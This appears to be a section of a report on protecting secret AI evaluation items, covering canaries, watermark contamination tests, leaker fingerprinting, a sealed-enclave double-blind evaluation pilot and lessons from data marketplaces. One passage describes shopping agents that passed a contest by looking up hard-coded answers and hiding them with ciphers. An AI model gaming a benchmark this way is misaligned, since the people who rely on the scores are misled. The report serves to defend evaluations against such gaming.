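The simplest tool is a marker string (often called a canary), a long random sequence of characters that the curator puts in every file. Honest developers can find and remove any file in their training data that contains it. A model that can complete the string was almost certainly trained on it, since the odds of guessing 32 random hexadecimal digits are about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. But anyone who leaks the items deliberately can delete the marker first. The marker also doesn't protect prompts logged during a test unless the prompts include it.

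A watermark is harder to remove because it is spread through the wording. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewords each question. For each word, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the model favours green words. To test a suspect model, the curator feeds it the questions and records which word it predicts at each point. A clean model should predict green words about half the time, and one that trained on the questions should predict them more often.

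Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of three watermarked benchmarks. When contamination raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark, by 5%, the statistical test for contamination gave a p-value below 0.001. Uncontaminated models gave p-values near 0.5. Rewording the questions to add the watermark mostly left scores unchanged, but it raised one small model's score from 38% to 42% on a sample of academic questions. The score also rose when they reworded the questions without a watermark, so a curator should give every model the same reworded version.

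Small batches give a weaker signal. If 200 questions provide 10,000 independent predictions, a model has to choose green words 51.5% of the time to reach a p-value of 0.001. With 1,000 questions of the same length, 50.7% is enough.

The p-value is the chance that a clean model would give a result at least as strong as the one observed, not an upper limit on the chance that the model is clean, as Sander and colleagues describe it. A curator who tested 100 clean models for five separate watermarks at the 0.001 level would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Such false alarms would raise f in the deposit formula.

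A watermark with a single key can show that a model trained on the items, but not which recipient leaked them. To identify the source, the curator can give each recipient a slightly different version. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) tested this for data that a provider sells in instalments. Each recipient's copy of a document had its own pattern of choices between many pairs of interchangeable synonyms, phrasings or punctuation marks. With 50 possible recipients, Oda could trace leaked documents with up to 30% paraphrasing. For tables, where the versions differed by small changes to the numbers, 40 leaked rows identified the right recipient every time under moderate noise.

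Two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and mix the versions. *NCorr-FP* (2025), which describes a similar scheme for tables, therefore uses Tardos codes, patterns designed so that a mixed copy can still be traced to the recipients who made it. Each recipient gets an accusation score based on the leaked copy, and the data owner accuses those who score above a threshold.

In Oda's system, the recipient signs a hash of its copy on delivery, so it can't deny having received that version. But the provider made the copy and could have leaked it, so the signature alone doesn't prove who did. In a commons, the curator would be a suspect as well as the recipient. The item's author could also leak it, having written the original. If the curator rewords every item before sending it to reviewers, a leaked copy in the original wording points to the author.

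All this assumes that someone finds the leaked copy. If a contributor gives the file privately to a training team, the only trace may be in the model. The curator could check which version of each item the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose each of 200 items has five versions, randomly assigned to five recipients. For a model that was not trained on a leaked copy, any one recipient's version should rank highest on about 40 items, with a standard deviation of about six. If the same recipient's version ranked highest on 70 items, that would be strong evidence of a leak. Nobody appears to have tested this on secret test items, and a developer could defeat it by rewording the items before training.

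This check and the watermark test both need more than a model's normal answers. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies may restrict access to a model's output probabilities because these can reveal its design. A company could run the tests itself, but it would have a reason to misreport the result. Running them inside sealed hardware would avoid both problems.

### The double-blind pilot

Sealed hardware addresses what Bucknall and colleagues call the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. An evaluator needs to run the model, but the model's owner doesn't want to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Running the test on the owner's servers instead could expose the questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this risk is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning test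 and not the fully hidden part.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot that kept both secret. The evaluators were AVERI, an AI-auditing nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. MLCommons supplied some of the prompts, and the nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the run. The evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, which no model had ever processed, covering hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

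The test ran in a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts everything in memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how the two sides can come to trust it:

1. The chip contains secret numbers from the factory, from which it derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the key.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, and the chip signs a report of the hashes. This step is called attestation.
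3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also sends a fresh random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. If everything matches, the two sides send in the encrypted model and prompts.
5. The program runs only after both have approved it, and the result goes to whomever they agreed on in advance.

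The fifth step is difficult because each side's code may also contain trade secrets, and hidden code could leak the other side's data. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that software can confirm that those parts call only approved operations, none of which can send data over a network.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers to its prompts. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure works, but not evidence of how safe the model is. It was a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the earlier trial used only public material. That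 trial ran GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot. They found legal agreements and code review more burdensome than computing. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which the team has not yet tried.

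### What the pilot still takes on trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the hardware makers keep their keys safe and don't collude with whoever runs the computers. In the pilot, Intel and Nvidia made the chips, and Google ran the computers. Google also owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust the company with the most to gain from seeing the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code, because each build includes private signing keys. AVERI knowingly accepted that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Gemini's code or check it all against the approved list, because some of it was proprietary and too difficult to replace.

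These are serious gaps, but the arrangement is safer than sending the prompts to Google's ordinary servers, where one logging mistake could expose them. A commons could reduce the trust required by renting the enclave from a cloud company whose models aren't being tested.

Sealing would also make deposits easier to enforce. When tests run on a developer's servers, a contributor accused of a leak can say it came from the developer's logs. If the test is sealed, the likely suspects are the author, the reviewers and the curator. Sealing would also make test items safer to reuse, so a commons wouldn't have to replace all of them every month as PeerBench does.

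Sealing doesn't stop a contributor from emailing its own items to a developer before the test begins. The enclave would then accurately report a contaminated score. Attestation is also limited when a language model does the grading. The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that attestation proves that the agreed program ran, but not that the language model does what people expect. If the grader's weights are public, a developer can also practise against an identical copy.

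Wrong answer keys may last longer in a sealed test. A developer that can read the items its model failed has a strong incentive to report the faulty ones, but after a sealed run it may see only a score. To compensate, the curator can pay independent experts to examine a random sample of the items, plus those that the strongest models failed, before reusing the batch.

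## What existing data marketplaces show

Most of the payment rules described so far exist only in proofs and simulations, but people already buy and sell data on a large scale. Companies sell datasets through online marketplaces, cryptocurrency projects pay strangers for predictions and evaluations, and specialist firms hire professionals to write tasks for AI developers. None of these businesses is a pool of secret test items, but some are similar enough to be useful comparisons.

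### Why data is hard to sell

A buyer can't tell what a dataset is worth without seeing it, but may no longer need to pay after seeing it. Data also have no natural unit of value. *What Is the Price of Data?* (Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2021) contrasts data with petrol. Two litres of petrol take similar cars about the same distance, but two datasets of equal size can hold very different amounts of useful information, and one buyer may use the same data a thousand times more than another.

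In *DaDaDa*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider three standard ways to set a price. Pricing by cost works badly for data because copies cost almost nothing, and pricing by expected income works badly because the seller can't predict what each buyer will earn. That leaves comparison with similar products, which is difficult when sellers hide their prices.

*A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) notes that many people can use the same data at once, though data can lose value to one user when a competitor has them too. Unlike most data, a secret test item loses value to everyone as more people hold it, because each holder could leak it. Its author can't spread the cost of writing it over many sales, so pricing by cost makes more sense for test items than for ordinary data.

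### What marketplaces charge

Azcoitia and colleagues listed about 180 data marketplaces and collected the catalogues of nine of them and of 29 independent sellers. They found 213,964 products, but 198,743 came from a single marketplace where almost everything was free. Of the 10,772 paid products, 4,162 had a clear price. Subscriptions had a median price of $1,417 a month and a maximum of $150,000 a month; one-off purchases had a median of $2,176 and a maximum of $500,000. Products under $100 a month were often tidied versions of free public data, such as company filings.

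Prices are still hard to find. Sun and colleagues collected 16,147 products from nine marketplaces and found a price above zero on only 30.5%. Another 42% were free, and buyers had to negotiate the price of the rest. Only 255 products came with a public sample, all on one marketplace.

Both studies recorded asking prices, which may differ from what buyers paid, and neither measured the quality of the data. Azcoitia and colleagues could explain more than 84% of the variation in prices from features of the listings. The product's description was the most influential feature in Sun and colleagues' pricing models. Sellers usually write these descriptions, so a high price is weak evidence of high quality.

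The ordinary marketplace model would suit a test pool badly. At the median one-off price, an organisation that spent $20,000 on 200 items would need ten buyers to recover its costs. If each buyer had the 5% yearly chance of leaking assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 40%. A commons avoids this risk by selling scores and keeping the items. Buyers still can't judge the items behind the scores, but the curator can show them a sample of retired ones. The sample should be random because a seller who chose it would probably choose its best work.

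### Which valuation methods the markets use

Marketplaces have rarely used the formulas that researchers designed for them. *Try Before You Buy* (2020) reports no known commercial use of designs that charge buyers by how much the data improve their models. When several sources contributed to one sale, marketplaces usually divided the money by simple rules, such as the volume of data. In 2022, Tian and colleagues still called it an open question how to build a real marketplace that uses Shapley values, protects privacy and ensures fair payment. Sun and colleagues write that the theoretical pricing mechanisms have not been validated on real marketplace prices.

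The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a few companies that come closer. Reklaim pays people for their personal data according to how much they share, taking into account the revenue and costs the data bring. Google's Ads Data Hub uses Shapley values to divide credit for a sale among advertising channels, not to pay people for data. The survey also lists Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, as a user of Shapley values, but Bittensor's developers describe a different rule, based on agreement.

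In theory, sellers would gain from Shapley payments by copying data or splitting their identities. Few have had the chance, so there is little commercial evidence on whether they would do it.

### What buyers got when they could not check

Poor data can sell for years, even in a market with a lot of money in it. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested the consumer profiles that data brokers sell to advertisers, in three field tests covering 19 brokers and more than 90 audience segments. Brokers infer from people's browsing that someone is, for example, a man aged 25 to 34 or a keen traveller. They keep their methods secret, and advertisers rarely know how accurate the labels are.

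In early 2016, Neumann and colleagues asked six advertising platforms to show a charity advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54. The platforms chose which data to buy and where to place the advertisement. On average, 59% of the views came from the target group, compared with 26.5% expected by chance. The best platform reached 72% and the worst 40%.

The other two tests examined the brokers' labels directly, by comparing them with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves:

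| Label | Average share correct | Group's share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The first two rows are weak evidence that some labels were worse than guessing. The right-hand column describes the whole population, not the panel, so a panel with more women than men would make every broker look worse at identifying men. Also, most brokers' labels for men aged 25–54 covered only ages 25 to 44. By the study's figures, men aged 25 to 44 are about 18% of internet users, so 24.4% may be slightly better than chance.

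The differences between brokers are more convincing because they don't depend on the population figures. The share of "man" labels that were correct ranged from 25.7% to 62.7%. Neumann and colleagues conclude that bought profiles often aren't worth the extra cost to advertisers, except when the advertising space is expensive.

This audit covers an old form of tracking, not test items, but it shows why a curator needs trusted answers of its own. Without the panel, an advertiser could not easily have told the best broker from the worst. The hidden checks described earlier would let a curator compare contributors in the same way.

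### Stakes on predictions that come true or don't

Numerai, an American hedge fund, has an easier problem because it can eventually check predictions against stock returns. It gives participants financial data with the companies and variables disguised, and they predict how the stocks will perform relative to one another. Participants can stake the fund's cryptocurrency on their predictions. Some weeks later, Numerai compares the predictions with actual returns, pays for good ones, and destroys part of the stake on bad ones.

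Numerai's payments are proportional to the stake, so a participant gains nothing by splitting a stake between two accounts that submit the same predictions. Participants would also struggle to sell their predictions elsewhere, because only Numerai knows which stocks the predictions refer to.

These rules make people bear the cost of their own bad work. They don't show that staking improves predictions, because people who already predict well may be more willing to stake. An honest participant can also lose money through bad luck.

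Test items have no comparable date on which their true quality becomes known. The nearest substitute is an expert audit when an item is retired, but an audit can miss errors and can't reveal whether the item leaked.

### Bittensor and the validators who copied

Bittensor shows what can happen when a market pays participants for agreeing with each other and no ground truth arrives later to correct them. It consists of many communities, called subnets, each with its own task, such as running AI models. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), 41% of new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator.

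The network takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake. It lowers any score above the median to the median, and pays validators more when less is cut from their scores. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes divide 100 points between two miners as 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60. The median is 50 for each miner, so the two validators who gave uneven scores have 90 points counted. A fourth validator who copies the median has all 100 counted. So does the honest validator who gave 50–50, but that validator can't expect to match the median every time.

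Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a paper by the network's developers, reports that some validators on the Bittensor network copied others' scores without evaluating any miners, and received equal or higher credit. It puts the rewards at stake at millions of dollars a month. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide for people who run subnets, explains that many large copiers waited for the scores to appear, submitted the median, and earned more per token staked than any single honest validator.

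*Bittensor Protocol* describes the payment system as resistant to collusion by validators with up to half of the stake. That protection didn't stop copiers, because they didn't need to collude or move the median.

The developers' main remedy was to hide the scores temporarily. Validators first publish a hash commitment and reveal their scores later, so a copier sees only old scores. Opentensor tested this in a simulation based on about two days of real data from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus, then compared its pay per token with the median validator's.

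Pushing the copier below the median took a delay of between 1.2 and 22.8 hours on 20 subnets. On the other ten, no delay up to about a day was enough. Even where hiding worked, it took away only a small part of the copier's pay. By default, validators keep 18% of what other people's stakes earn through them, so a copier would earn more by lending its stake to another validator only if its relative pay fell below 82%. That happened on none of the 30 subnets. Opentensor concluded that copiers would probably remain.

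Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed a second measure, which adjusts the payment formula separately for each miner to penalise validators who react to others. The network launched a new version of the hiding system in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. The new version encrypts the scores and reveals them after a set delay.

It is less clear how well the measures work now. *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site TAO Daily, quotes a stake-management company as saying that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is "now negligible". The company credits both its own product and the network's defences, but offers no measurements. Equal returns wouldn't solve the problem, because a copier still saves the cost of the evaluation.

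Hiding scores also fails when the rankings hardly change. Bittensor warns subnet owners that old scores then stay accurate enough to copy profitably. This is a serious limitation for a commons that pays members to run tests, because a released model's ability usually changes little from month to month. A lazy evaluator could report last month's score and be nearly right, even on new items. As with CoEvalChain, asking for the result on every item would be safer.

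### Hard-coded answers in a shopping contest

Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a subnet where the company ORO runs a contest for AI agents that shop online. Within weeks, agents that didn't shop at all dominated the leaderboard. They matched each question to a stored product number and scored over 90%. When ORO began searching the code for stored answers, some miners disguised the answers with simple ciphers.

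ORO then split the contest into two stages, so agents now qualify on public problems and compete for the prize on hidden ones. The company treats the hidden problems as public after one use. A language model also checks whether an agent's recorded reasoning looks genuine, though a miner could presumably learn to fake that too. Schilbe says that in the first three contests, agents with good qualifying scores also did well on the hidden problems.

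This is the operator's description of its own product, and it gives no figures for the improvement. It's plausible, since paying for scores on published problems leads directly to the cheating. The operator is also open about how hard it is to keep test items secret when validators can collude with miners.

### Firms that sell expert work

The closest commercial analogue to a test pool is the industry that sells professionals' work to AI developers. Its best-documented company is Mercor, founded in 2023, which recruits people such as lawyers, doctors and engineers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that The Information obtained from a financial document. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large AI models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, a commons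 would pay about $30,000 for a batch of items whose writers received $20,000.

The Chinese feature article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) follows a contractor with the pseudonym Katya. She followed an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but closed the page when it asked her to talk to an AI interviewer on camera. Weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply to Mercor and completed the interview. The offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

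These are the same parts that make up a test item, although the client may use them for training. Hourly pay gives contractors less reason to rush than a flat fee per item, but it gives them some reason to work slowly, which monitoring could help detect. Katya's managers never told her which company's model she was working on. Not knowing this would make it harder for a contributor to favour a particular model.

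The project paused two days after she started, and Mercor soon cancelled it. Her experience alone can't represent the roughly 30,000 professionals who Mercor says work through it each week. But the threat of losing future work is a weak deterrent if people expect the work to disappear anyway. A commons that relied on reputation instead of deposits would need to offer contributors steadier work.

Mercor has also lost business over a security failure. Meta suspended its work with the company after an attack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to a Wired report cited by 茄子. Losing such a customer is a real penalty, but evidently a bearable one. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks to raise money at twice its valuation of the previous October. But customers can react this way only to a breach they hear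 about, so they would have no reason to leave if a contractor quietly passed a file to a rival.

Data vendors' sales to competing developers are now publicly disputed. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants more Chinese developers as clients. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the American government can use existing law to stop such sales.

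In December 2026, the founders of micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor for the same customers, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed having such clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The accusation does not prove that Mercor sold one client's data to another.

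A vendor can also weaken a file's value without reselling it, because the same experts can use what they learned from one client to write similar tasks for the next. The transfer of rights that Soohak's contributors signed would forbid them to sell the same question twice, but a rule against writing similar questions would be much harder to enforce. So a commons that buys secret items from such a firm should ask whether the people who wrote them also write training tasks for the developers it tests.

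### How close each market comes to a secret test pool

The cases differ most on four points:

| | Is the truth later revealed? | Who bears the cost of bad data? | What controls identity? | Can the seller resell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data marketplaces | Only if someone runs an audit | The buyer | Usually a named seller | Yes, repeatedly |
| Numerai | Yes, by stock returns | The participant, up to the stake, and the fund | Mainly the stake | Hardly, since the data are disguised |
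| Bittensor | For some tasks | Users and honest participants | Mainly the stake | Others can copy scores once they are public |
| Expert-data firms | Rarely in full | The client, and the firm if the client leaves | Interviews, background checks and monitoring | The authors can write similar tasks |
| Secret test pool | Partly, when experts audit retired items | The users of the scores | The curator's knowledge of its members | Yes, but it can ruin the test |

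Expert-data firms resemble a test pool most closely, because they commission the same kind of work and can check who does it. But bad work harms different people in the two cases. A developer that buys useless training tasks may notice that its model fails to improve, and can switch vendors. If a test contains useless or leaked items, the developer may benefit from them, while the regulators and customers who rely on the scores can't see the problem. A commons therefore can't rely on developers' complaints to maintain quality, as an ordinary vendor can.

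Bittensor is a good comparison for the part of a pool that reviews items or runs tests, since its validators also judge work that often has no official answer. The danger of copying is probably smaller in a commons of known institutions, which have reputations to protect and can agree to inspections. But Bittensor's copiers could profit without anonymity, as long as the rules paid for agreement and they could easily predict what the other validators would say.

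Numerai's method would transfer best to items about future events, such as whether a model's forecast comes true. The answers don't exist when the contributor submits the question, so nobody can leak them, and the contributor can't falsify them because later events determine them. Few questions about dangerous chemistry or harmful advice can take that form.
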